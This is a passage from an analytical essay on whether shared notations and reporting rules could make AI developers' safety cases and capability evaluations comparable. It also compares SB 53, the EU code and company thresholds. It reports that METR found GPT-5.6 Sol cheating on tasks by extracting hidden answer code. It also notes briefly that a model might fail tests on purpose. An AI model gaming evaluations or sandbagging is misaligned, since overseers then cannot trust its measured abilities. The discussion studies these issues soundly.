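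OMG later standardised a notation for describing processes too, the Software & Systems Process Engineering Metamodel (SPEM), whose second version dates from 2008. A company can use it to record that a tester (a role) reviews the design (a task) and writes a report (a work product). But SPEM doesn't specify which roles, tasks or work products a company should have. Two companies could both describe their processes in SPEM even if only one of them ever tested its software.

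Essence, which OMG published in 2014 and Jacobson helped to promote, goes a little further. It identifies seven things every software project should track, including its requirements, its team and the software system. Each has a series of named states with a checklist for reaching them. Requirements, for instance, progress from "conceived" to "fulfilled". Teams can choose their own practices and still describe their progress in the same terms.

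Something similar might work for AI safety cases. A standard could define the states of a hazard as "identified", "analysed", "controlled" and "accepted", with a short checklist for each, and let developers choose how to reach them. A reader could then see whether a developer had analysed a hazard before accepting it. As with any checklist, the reader would learn less about how thorough the analysis was.

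The most ambitious repair is the second version of SysML, a language for designing systems such as aircraft and cars that combine software with hardware. The first version, from 2007, was a profile of UML and inherited many of its ambiguities. OMG gave final approval to SysML version 2 in mid-2025 and has published it as a formal specification. It made three main changes:

- **A formal basis.** Version 2 rests on a small new language, the Kernel Modeling Language, instead of on UML. OMG defined the core of this language in mathematical logic.
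- **A text form.** Engineers can write a model as text as well as draw it. For example, `part wardPump : Pump;` declares a part called "wardPump" of the type "Pump".
- **A programming interface.** Other software can look up or change parts of a model through a standard set of commands, so engineers don't have to export the whole model as a file.

These changes address specific weaknesses in UML and XMI. OMG also provides rules for converting models from version 1, which matters because companies have years of work in the old form. Version 2 is too new to have a long record of use, and a well-defined language can still fail if engineers find it too complicated.

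UML's history only partly supports the hope that an easy agreement on notation will lead to harder ones later. OMG returned to the harder questions, but fUML came 14 years after UML and covered only part of it. If AI developers agreed on a notation in 2027 and took as long to agree on meanings, they would finish in 2041.

### How far the comparison with safety cases holds

A software design eventually becomes running code, and engineers can compare the two. If A and B disagree about the pump, they can send it a "finish" signal and an alarm at the same time and see what happens. This test often gives an answer in seconds. Engineers don't always make this comparison, and in the survey by Forward and Lethbridge, 68% agreed that keeping models up to date with the code was a problem.

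A safety argument has no equivalent check. A developer can rerun its tests, but that wouldn't settle its claim that its AI model gives attackers no significant help. A serious attack might show that the claim was false, though investigators may never learn whether the attacker used the model. Years without an attack would be weak evidence that the claim was true. Two readers could therefore interpret "significant" differently for a long time without discovering it, so UML's record is, if anything, too encouraging a guide to how well a standard notation would work for safety cases.

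Engineers also had less reason to be vague in UML than developers do in a safety case. An engineer drawing a design for a colleague generally wants the colleague to understand it, since a mistake means more work for both of them. A company that wants to release a model may benefit from a claim that sounds stronger than it is. If a notation doesn't define "catastrophic", some developers will choose the definition that makes their claim easiest to support.

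Other differences favour safety cases. Thousands of companies have used UML, often for diagrams that nobody outside the project read. The handful of frontier AI developers might each write only a few safety cases a year, so a regulator could spend weeks on one case and question its authors about every important term. That resembles the conversations in which Petre's interviewees found UML most helpful. The advantage disappears if the developer simply publishes the document, or if only its own staff review it.

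GSN is also far smaller than UML. Its core has six elements, while the UML specification had passed 800 pages by 1999. Readers should therefore have fewer chances to misunderstand GSN's symbols, despite the disputes over context. A formal definition like fUML could establish exactly what an arrow from one goal to another commits the author to, though not what the author means by the free text in the boxes.

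UML's history is good evidence that a common notation isn't enough to give diagrams a common meaning, but much weaker evidence that a common process would have done so. The ambiguous diamond, the unspecified order of events and the incompatible files all came from gaps in the standards or the tools, so two companies that both followed the Unified Process could still have disagreed about the alarm.

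OMG dealt with such gaps more directly in its interchange tests, by giving everyone the same diagram and comparing the results. Safety engineers could do the same with arguments. They could invent an AI model, write test reports and a description of its safeguards, and ask five developers to produce a GSN case from them. If one team treated the misuse filter as context and another as a claim that needed evidence, the standard's maintainers would know which rule to tighten. They could then publish an agreed version of the case as a reference, like the complete worked example that Artim had wanted for UML in 1997.

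## Whether people who read the same notation reach the same judgement

Regulators and customers have to work out from the finished diagram what a safety case claims and whether the evidence is good enough. If two competent readers disagree about a single safety case, they are unlikely to agree on which of two is stronger. Asking five developers to draw the same evidence in GSN would not measure this disagreement, because it would test the people who write safety cases.

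### Two reviewers and three safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues at the University of Virginia and NASA, provides some indirect evidence. The researchers wanted to know which kinds of bad reasoning occur in real safety cases, rather than whether readers agree. They found eight public safety arguments and chose three that people outside the industry could follow. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked every step that seemed faulty and wrote down why. They then compared notes and agreed on which comments identified real fallacies.

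The first case supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The second was a preliminary study of managing all European airspace as one system. The third concerned a proposed store for radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation.

| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Marked by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | Nine pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
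| Whole airspace | Two pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Waste store | 22 pages of prose | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The total for the waste store is lower than reviewer A's count because the two reviewers later agreed that one of the three steps was sound.

In the aircraft separation case, the two reviewers agreed on only four of the 29 faults. Part of the difference arose because the argument used the same bad inference 15 times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few while reviewer B marked it every time. But if that inference counts as a single fault, it is still the only one of 15 different faults that both reviewers marked. Each reviewer also found two places where the wording was ambiguous or misleading, none of which the other found.

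Some of the disagreement may be about labels. Patrick Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, points out that one bad step can fit the definitions of several fallacies, so nobody should expect reviewers to match perfectly. One common fault in the aircraft separation case was evidence that didn't support the claim directly above it. For example, one claim was that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of the four statements supporting it were only that someone had specified parts of the training. Two readers could notice this same problem, and one might call the statements irrelevant while the other might say that important evidence was missing.

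The study has other limits. Both reviewers belonged to the research team, which used two reviewers so that they would find more faults, not to measure how well they agreed. Reviewer A also had more training in logic, which may be why A found a wider variety of faults in the aircraft separation case. Two equally trained readers might agree more.

Still, the second reviewer was clearly worth having, and there were probably more faults to find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same calculation for the whole airspace case gives 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or about 20 faults, six more than the reviewers found between them. It assumes that every fault is equally easy to spot, but some are surely harder than others, so the true number could well be higher.

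However, extra reviewers cost money. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) describes reviewing as manual work that needs expensive expertise, and proposes using software to find fallacies.

The two reviewers agreed more on the overall result, since both found the waste store's safety case the most compelling. That is encouraging for anyone who only wants to rank safety cases, although two people choosing at random among three cases would pick the same one a third of the time. A regulator usually also has to tell a developer what to fix, and the reviewers would have given quite different advice on that.

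### Diagrams and prose

The waste store's case was the only one the reviewers read in prose, and it had by far the fewest faults. This doesn't show that prose is better, because different people wrote the three cases about different systems, and both airspace cases were preliminary. A fair test would present the same argument in prose and in notation, and randomly assign readers to one or the other.

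In *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, Heavner and Holloway (2017) think diagrams put some readers off, because a reader has to learn what each symbol means and where to start before reaching the argument. They offer two alternatives, one written like a short paper and the other laid out as a table. They don't say which is better, and they base the designs on research into how people learn from texts, not on a trial with people who review safety cases.

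In the version written like a paper, the author first states the main conclusion and lists the claims beneath it from the top down. The author then argues for those claims from the bottom up, so that readers see the support for each claim before they have to accept it. A glossary comes last. The order changes because some studies found that readers solve problems better when an outline doesn't match the text that follows.

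Heavner and Holloway also cite research suggesting that people who are new to a subject learn more from a text that spells out every step, while people who know the subject learn more when they have to fill some gaps themselves. They therefore recommend the paper format for newcomers and suggest that the table may suit readers who know the subject.

If those results carry over to safety cases, a single compulsory layout would suit some readers better than others. A civil servant and an AI researcher might need different versions of the same argument, which software could perhaps produce from one SACM file. The results may not carry over, though, because the research measured things such as how much people remembered, and someone can remember an argument without noticing that it is wrong.

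Layout might also change how convincing an argument seems. Heavner and Holloway advise authors to give each assumption or piece of background only once, since repetition may make readers more confident in the system than they should be. A developer could cite the same successful test under five claims without breaking any rule of GSN, and readers might feel that they had seen five pieces of evidence.

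### One context box, several meanings

Readers can also disagree about what a symbol commits the author to. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, examined GSN's context element, the box that holds background information. An example in the 2011 version of the GSN standard has the goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate", with a context box labelled "Control System Definition". Graydon saw three ways to read the box:

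- It asserts that the system in use matches the definition.
- It identifies which system the argument is about.
- It points to a document where the reader can find more details.

The choice between them can change the top claim. The goal in the GSN diagram for the fictitious Model M was that M gives low-skilled attackers no significant help in deployment D. The diagram's context box described D as a public coding assistant with a misuse filter. Suppose the developer switches the filter off for a week because it blocks too many harmless requests.

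| How the reader takes the context | What the goal means | Was the safety case wrong that week? |
|---|---|---|
| As an assertion that the filter is on | M gives no significant help as the public actually uses it | Yes, because the assertion was false |
| As a definition of D | M gives no significant help while the filter is on | No, because the case didn't cover that week |
| As a pointer to background | Unclear, because the reader may rely on any part of the background | Unclear |

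A customer who had read the context box as an assertion would feel misled, and the developer, reading the same box differently, could reply that it had never promised to keep the filter on.

Graydon also shows how such a difference could make a review fail. Suppose two reviewers divide up a large safety case that has a list of hazards in a context box. The first thinks the box only explains the phrase "hazard list", so sees nothing to check. The second, working further down, takes the box as a claim that the list is complete and assumes the first has checked it. The system could then go into service with a serious hazard missing from the list.

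Even people who knew GSN extremely well were using context in two incompatible ways, so this confusion isn't just carelessness. Under the 2011 standard, authors were not supposed to use context for information that supports a claim. In the same year, a group that included Graydon and Tim Kelly, one of GSN's creators, proposed a way of structuring arguments in which authors had to show that each context was appropriate and trustworthy, which makes sense only if the context asserts something.

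Graydon proposes using context only to explain terms. The argument's author writes a term, a colon and its explanation, and readers treat the argument as if the explanation had replaced the term everywhere below. Anything that could be true or false has to go somewhere else, such as in a goal. For Model M, the context would become "Deployment D: the public coding assistant with its misuse filter on". The author would have to add a goal such as "The filter is on whenever the public uses M" and support it with evidence.

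This makes diagrams larger, but it would settle the argument about the week without a filter. Graydon acknowledged that he had few published examples for checking whether the rule covered every use of context. SCSC has since revised the standard, but its rules for converting context into SACM still differ from OMG's, so developers would still need to state how they use context elements.

### Would formal logic settle the disagreements?

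Because ordinary words are easy to misread, some computer scientists want to write safety arguments in a formal language that software can check. Graydon distinguishes three things this might mean. The first is fixed rules for joining the parts of an argument, which GSN and CAE already have. The second is replacing sentences with symbols. The third is making the reasoning deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The dispute is mainly about the last two.

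John Rushby, whose survey of safety cases found no agreed method for grading arguments, has been a prominent supporter of using formal logic in them. As Graydon describes it, Rushby proposed in 2010 to translate whichever parts of an argument suited formal logic and leave the rest in words. Software would check the translated parts, so experts could spend their time on questions that needed judgement. By 2013 Rushby was arguing that evaluating a safety argument should be largely a matter of calculation. A reviewer could, for example, remove an assumption and use the software to check whether the conclusion still followed. If the reviewer of Model M's case removed the assumption that M can help attackers in only two ways, the software would show that the top claim no longer had enough support.

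Graydon's main objection is that software can check the form of an argument but not what its words refer to. He gives a program these premises:

```
The Desert Bank is a bank.
A bank is next to a river.
```

The program concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. A person sees immediately that "bank" has two meanings, but the program treats both as the same symbol.

The same mistake would be harder to spot in an AI safety case. Model M's developer defined "low-skilled" attackers as people with no job or formal training in computer security, which includes many experienced programmers. If the people in the developer's trial had never written code, M might be useless to them but very useful to a programmer. A proof that used the symbol `low_skilled` for both groups would still be formally valid.

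Graydon also questions whether bad logic is common enough to justify the effort. The 45 faults that Greenwell and colleagues found fall into seven kinds, none of which is strictly an error of logical form. One argument, for instance, inferred that an airspace was safe because each of its regions was safe, and overlooked handovers of aircraft between controllers in different regions. An author could write that inference as a formal rule, and the software would apply it without reporting an error.

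A third objection is that many of the managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who have to read safety cases can't read symbolic logic. Formal notation would do more harm than good if it caused these readers to make more mistakes than the software prevented. Graydon reviewed 20 papers, dating up to about 2014, that proposed some kind of formalisation, and found none with substantial evidence that the benefits outweighed such drawbacks.

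Rushby had anticipated part of this when he wrote that the value of formal checking depends on whether unsound logic is a significant danger in real safety cases, and called for experiments to find out. He suspected that unsound logic might be such a danger, because software had found subtle flaws in his own proofs. Graydon credits him as the only surveyed researcher who openly treated the benefits as a hypothesis.

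Charles Haley and colleagues, who work on security requirements, defend formal arguments differently. They have the author first write a formal proof that a system meets its security requirements, to find out which assumptions the conclusion needs, and then support those assumptions with ordinary arguments. In one of their examples, the proof depends on the assumption that only human resources staff have valid credentials, so the author has to explain how staff receive their credentials and why the people issuing them are honest. Some of their industrial partners wanted to skip the proof and go straight to the ordinary arguments.

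This seems a better reason for formal logic than catching bad deductions. To finish a proof about Model M, the developer would have to add a premise connecting the people in the trial with real attackers, and readers could then challenge it. But if the developer used the same symbol for both groups, the proof would not need that premise. With the CAE building blocks, the developer states the same information as a side condition in plain English, which more people can read. Either approach could help readers agree on what a conclusion depends on. They might still disagree about whether the trial was realistic, and most disagreement about an AI safety case would probably be about that.

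### Putting a number on confidence

Another possible solution is for reviewers to convert their judgements into scores. If one developer's safety case scored 0.80 and another's scored 0.77, a customer could compare them without reading either. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested 12 methods for calculating such scores and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. For the other three, the published papers had no example suitable as a basis for a fair test.

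In one of the nine, a method by Ayoub and colleagues, the reviewer divides a total of 1 among "sufficient", "insufficient" and "uncertain" for each piece of evidence. The method uses a formula to combine the scores for independent pieces of evidence that support the same claim, and it averages the scores for claims about different hazards.

Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards. The engineers say they have eliminated the first 20, each with a mathematical proof that the reviewer rates 0.8 sufficient, 0.1 insufficient and 0.1 uncertain. They say the last hazard is extremely unlikely, and support this with an analysis rated 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 and with test results rated 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The calculation is as follows:

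```
Hazard 21:  (0.7×0.5 + 0.7×0.3 + 0.2×0.5) / (1 − 0.7×0.2 − 0.1×0.5)
            = 0.66 / 0.81 = 0.815

All hazards:  (20×0.800 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801
```

Now suppose someone discovers that the engineers entered the wrong premises into the software that produced the proof for hazard 20. That proof is now worthless, and the reviewer lowers its rating from 0.8 to 0.05:

```
All hazards:  (19×0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765
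```

The score has hardly changed, even though there is no longer good reason to think the engineers have dealt with hazard 20. Ayoub and colleagues rejected one argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency, but here the uncertainty is only 0.096, so the case would still pass. Graydon and Holloway also kept all 20 proofs and added operating records in which hazard 21 occurred far more often than the limit allowed, and the system still scored 0.777.

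An AI developer could get a similar result by handling 20 minor risks well and biological weapons badly. The developer could give biological weapons a much greater weight in the average, but the method doesn't specify how to choose the weights.

The score also depends on how the engineers count hazards, which is partly arbitrary. If they combined the first 19 hazards into one, also rated 0.8, the system and its faulty proof would be unchanged, but the average would fall to (0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) ÷ 3, or about 0.56. A developer could therefore raise its score by splitting the risks it had handled well into smaller ones.

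Multiplying the ratings instead of averaging them would stop good results from hiding a bad one, but small doubts about many claims would then combine into a low score. Twenty claims that are each 95% certain multiply to only 36%. Cyra and Górski's method multiplies ratings for some types of argument. Graydon and Holloway tried it on a system with 20 hazards, where the reviewer was sure that engineers had controlled four, had very high confidence about 13 and had high confidence about the other three. The result was very low confidence that the system was safe. A system with strong evidence that one hazard was out of control scored only slightly worse.

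Cyra and Górski tested their method by giving 31 master's students simple arguments, telling them how good the premises were, and asking how strongly each conclusion followed. The students chose from four verdicts, from "rejectable" to "acceptable", and six levels of confidence. When they assessed the same conclusion a second time, with the same premises, their answers typically moved by between 0.6 and 1.0 of a category. A calculation based on such answers can't be very precise.

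The method's results differed from the students' answers about as much as the students differed from their own earlier answers. That is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski adjusted and tested the method on the same answers, which could make it look more accurate than it is. The reported results also don't show how much the students differed from one another, which matters more for comparing reviewers.

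Nair and colleagues offer even weaker evidence for another method. They presented the method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments of evidence more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway note that survey participants may give the answer they think the researchers want, and that these experts had no data on accuracy.

Supporters could reply that a method may fail in a few odd cases and still do better on average than unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway accept that this is possible, but say that showing it would take experiments or historical studies. The odd cases also matter more in safety cases than elsewhere, because a single neglected hazard among many well-controlled ones isn't unusual, and finding it is one of the main reasons to review a safety case.

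Graydon and Holloway suggest first testing whether different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar scores. If they don't, the method isn't measuring confidence. But similar scores prove little, since a method that always gave a score of "medium" would also produce them. Until a method has also been shown to predict which systems are safe, a regulator with several reviewers would learn more from their separate lists of faults than from an average of their scores, because the regulator can ask the developer about each specific fault.

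## Whether the same claim from two developers rests on the same evidence

Reviewers can ask about a fault only if the safety case shows some sign of it. A test result is often a single line in a diagram, which may leave out most of what determines how strongly the result supports the claim. Two developers can therefore present identical arguments and results, yet have very different grounds for their claims.

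### Two developers who both report 0 of 50

The following example is invented. Developers A and B each claim that their model can't help low-skilled attackers break into computer systems, and both draw the same inability argument in GSN:

```
G1 (goal) The model gives low-skilled attackers no significant
          help with breaking into computer systems
   supported by:
     G2 (goal) The model cannot solve the kinds of hacking
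               task that such an attack requires
        supported by:
          Sn1 (solution) Test report: 0 of 50 tasks solved
```

Both developers used the same 50 tasks. A let its model try each task once, in a plain chat window. B let its model try each task ten times and gave it a command line, so that the model could run programs and see what happened. B would have counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts had succeeded.

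Suppose that A's model has the same chance, p, of solving each task, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all 50 is (1 − p)<sup>50</sup>. To find the highest rate that A's result leaves open, with 95% one-sided confidence, set that chance to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^50 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058
```

A's zero is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8%. At any higher rate, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every task.

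A rate of 5% may sound harmless, but an attacker who fails can try again. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then:

```
1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40
```

So A's test can't rule out a model that would succeed for two in five attackers who each made ten attempts, which makes "the model cannot solve" much too strong a reading of the result.

On the same assumptions, B's zero successes in 500 attempts are compatible with a success rate of at most 0.6% per attempt. The table shows how likely each developer would be to report 0 of 50 if its model had a given success rate.

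| True chance of success per attempt | A reports 0 of 50 | B reports 0 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 61% |
| 1% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 8% | Less than one in a billion |

These figures don't account for the difference in tools. A model that can run programs will probably do better on each attempt than one that can only describe them, so B's zero is more informative than the table indicates. No formula gives the size of that advantage, so someone would have to measure it by running the same model with and without the command line.

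B's bound of 0.6% assumes that all tasks are equally difficult. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the bound then fails because ten attempts at one task reveal less about other tasks than single attempts at ten different ones. B still has the better test. If a model solves two of the 50 tasks half the time and never solves the other 48, A has a one in four chance of seeing no successes, and B about one in a million. But if the 50 tasks are a random sample of some larger set, B can say with 95% confidence only that its model solves at most 5.8% of that set within ten attempts. Both developers could then put "at most 5.8%" in their safety cases, although A's figure would refer to single attempts and B's to ten attempts per task.

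The attempts may not be independent either. If a wrong network address made every task impossible, both developers would get a zero whatever their models could do. The calculation also applies to real attacks only if the tasks resemble them, and it doesn't account for a model that failed on purpose.

### Real scores that depended on the test conditions

Differences like these are not confined to invented examples. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR got three quite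 different results, depending on how it counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust, and says that the prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

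Suppose a safety standard set a limit of 40 hours. For the same model on the same tasks, a developer that counted cheating as failure would report a pass and one that left it out would report a clear fail, without either of them lying. The right choice depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do a programmer's job should probably count cheating as failure. But a model that finds and exploits bugs in its test environment has shown some skill at hacking, so counting those attempts as failures in a safety case about cyberattacks could hide the ability the case is meant to assess.

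METR still concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A GSN diagram that cited "METR evaluation" under that conclusion would lead readers to think the time horizon supported it.

The second case concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. It isn't a safety test, but it shows how much the software around a model can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two "harnesses", the programs that connect the model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.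 These are some of the results, by how much reasoning the testers told the model to do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Anyone could truthfully say that the same model scored 17.5% or 99.9%. A company would prefer the higher number when advertising its model and the lower one when arguing that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

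The Provider Adapter produced the higher scores for less money. Its best run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best run with the Standard harness. A standard that asked developers to report only their spending on elicitation would therefore have misled readers.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, press reports, including its own, widely compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. Five weeks before Astra's results, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had publicly described the effect of the same kind of settings on the older model.

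ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labelled, because they measure different things. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same minimal conditions, so it is better for ranking them. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with features designed for it. An attacker who could buy access to those features would use them, so a safety case ought to rely on the second kind of test. A single common measurement is therefore hard to get, because testing every model under the same conditions may underestimate them all by different amounts, and getting the best from each model means testing them under different conditions.

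### What California and the EU make developers write down

Two sets of rules already specify what frontier developers should document but leave them many choices about how to work. These rules are a practical test of how much a documentation standard can do to make safety claims comparable.

*California SB 53* (2025) applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and its response to incidents. When a company releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

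The legislature gave inconsistent reporting as a reason for SB 53, and declared a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the law mainly standardises the list of subjects. Each company defines its own thresholds and chooses its own tests, and the reporting requirements don't include the number of attempts, the tools or the scoring rules.

SB 53 settles the meaning of one important term, "catastrophic risk", which must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. This gives every company the same definition for its legal reports, but not for everything else it writes. OpenAI says the framework it wrote before these laws may define the term differently.

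Besides regulating documents, California's law requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. The state therefore enforces a process that the developer chose. If A's framework calls for one attempt at each task and B's calls for ten, both companies can fully comply with the law.

The EU's requirements are much more specific. They come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to those obligations. A company that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" before it puts a model on the market.

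| Subject | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The company describes how it defines and assesses its own | The company sets its own, but they must be measurable, and its model must not have reached the highest |
| Test results | A summary | All relevant results, the scoring method and at least five random samples from each test |
| Elicitation | No specific requirement | A description, and methods that are at least state of the art |
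| Outside evaluators | The extent of their involvement | Outside tests, unless the model is similar to a safe one or the company can't find qualified evaluators |
| Main reader | The public, with redactions | The AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary |

The Model Report must also contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, but the European Commission doesn't require any particular notation for it.

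In California, the invented developers A and B could both publish the summary "0 of 50 tasks solved". SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A might well be able to defend its summary on those grounds.

In Europe, both companies would have to tell the AI Office how they elicited and scored their models' performance. Company A would probably also breach the code, because signatories have to match the elicitation abilities of the attackers they are worried about, and real attackers can make more than one attempt. The AI Office could see the difference between the two zeros, but the public might not, because the public summary needs to give only a "high-level" description of the results and can leave out commercially sensitive information.

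The EU code improves on SB 53 partly by requiring more disclosure and partly by regulating the testing itself. For example, it gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most tests. It is therefore a mix of an artifact standard and a process standard. Calling for "state-of-the-art" methods instead of naming them partly keeps the code from going out of date, but two companies could disagree about what the state of the art is.

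Companies can start from METR's (2025) sample framework for the EU code, which has labels linking its passages to the code's requirements. If several companies adapted it, their frameworks would be easier to compare in form.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that California still has to decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be. They describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify what the companies say. They also say that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, so requiring elicitation details could have effects well beyond California.

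### One biological threshold in three companies' words

Each company writes its own framework, and the published ones differ considerably. AI help with biological weapons is a good risk to compare, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all covered it for some time.

OpenAI's threshold in the table below comes from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU code. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), which compares twelve companies' policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their policies, so the table shows their thresholds as they stood then.

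| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Someone with a basic relevant technical background | Someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Someone with low to medium resources |
| What the help achieves | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
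| How much help | "Meaningful" | "Significant" | Enough to cause that harm in set scenarios |
| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated in the threshold | The situation without generative AI |

A model could cross one of the three thresholds and not another, even though they look similar. Suppose a model helps a biology graduate with little money to grow a known pathogen, but doesn't help the graduate release it. On a literal reading, the model crosses OpenAI's threshold, because the graduate has created a known threat. It doesn't cross Anthropic's, which also requires deployment. Whether it crosses Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm someone expects to follow. "Our model is below the threshold for biological weapons" would therefore be a different claim from each company.

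The names of the levels add to the confusion. OpenAI's older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, calls the threshold in the table "High" and reserves "Critical" for more serious abilities, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's newer framework defines the two levels almost identically but calls them Tier 2 and Tier 3. Microsoft's policy rates a model "Critical" if it makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known threat. Google DeepMind bases its policy on thresholds called "Critical Capability Levels". A customer who read that one company's model had reached a critical level and another's hadn't would learn very little about which was more dangerous.

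Companies also require different evidence before saying that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed one when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a sensible precaution, but it means "reached Tier 2" can describe either a model shown to be dangerous or one whose test results were inconclusive. A less cautious company might place a model with the same results below its threshold.

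#### What each company says about its conclusion

All three companies refer to acceptable risk, but each decides for itself what counts as acceptable, as with "catastrophic". OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding. Under the policy that METR compared, Anthropic's safeguards were meant to reduce risk "to acceptable levels". Google DeepMind (2025) describes assessments that end by explicitly deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

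Even one company's safety claims may not be comparable over time, because its policy can change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy tied each capability level to a set of safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on risk reports and an appendix on the safety levels. Anyone comparing two Anthropic models released a year apart would first have to check which policy applied to each. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also introduced a new kind of threshold, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas of risk.

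#### Elicitation and outside review

METR found statements about bringing out a model's full capabilities in seven of the twelve policies, including those of all three companies. These statements express an intention to avoid underestimating a model, but readers can't tell from them whether the company made one attempt or ten. OpenAI's newer framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools and methods may appear later. On that view, A shouldn't describe its zero as an upper limit on its model's abilities.

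To see what developers actually do, a reader has to look at reports on particular models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about elicitation with what the EU code requires. It covers models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to one entry, a developer reported "pass@5" results in weapons-related tests, meaning that a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. With that detail, a reader can begin to compare the result with A's single attempt or B's ten.

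The companies' arrangements for outside review also differ:

- **OpenAI** may use expert consultations and third-party evaluations to check its own test results. It takes advice from outside experts on its justification "as available and appropriate".
- **Anthropic** has rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports, giving them access and deciding what their reviews should contain. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the company's board, request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers.
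- **Google DeepMind** added a section on governance to its framework in April 2026, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, calls the section thin. It concludes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with "limited external accountability".

"Externally reviewed" could mean that outsiders ran some of the tests, advised on the conclusion or read the finished report. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve policies, so a reader can infer little from the presence of a heading. Its comparison helps readers find where each company discusses a subject, which makes the policies comparable in form, but METR warns that each policy is unique and that some differ substantially.

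### Disclosing the process without prescribing it

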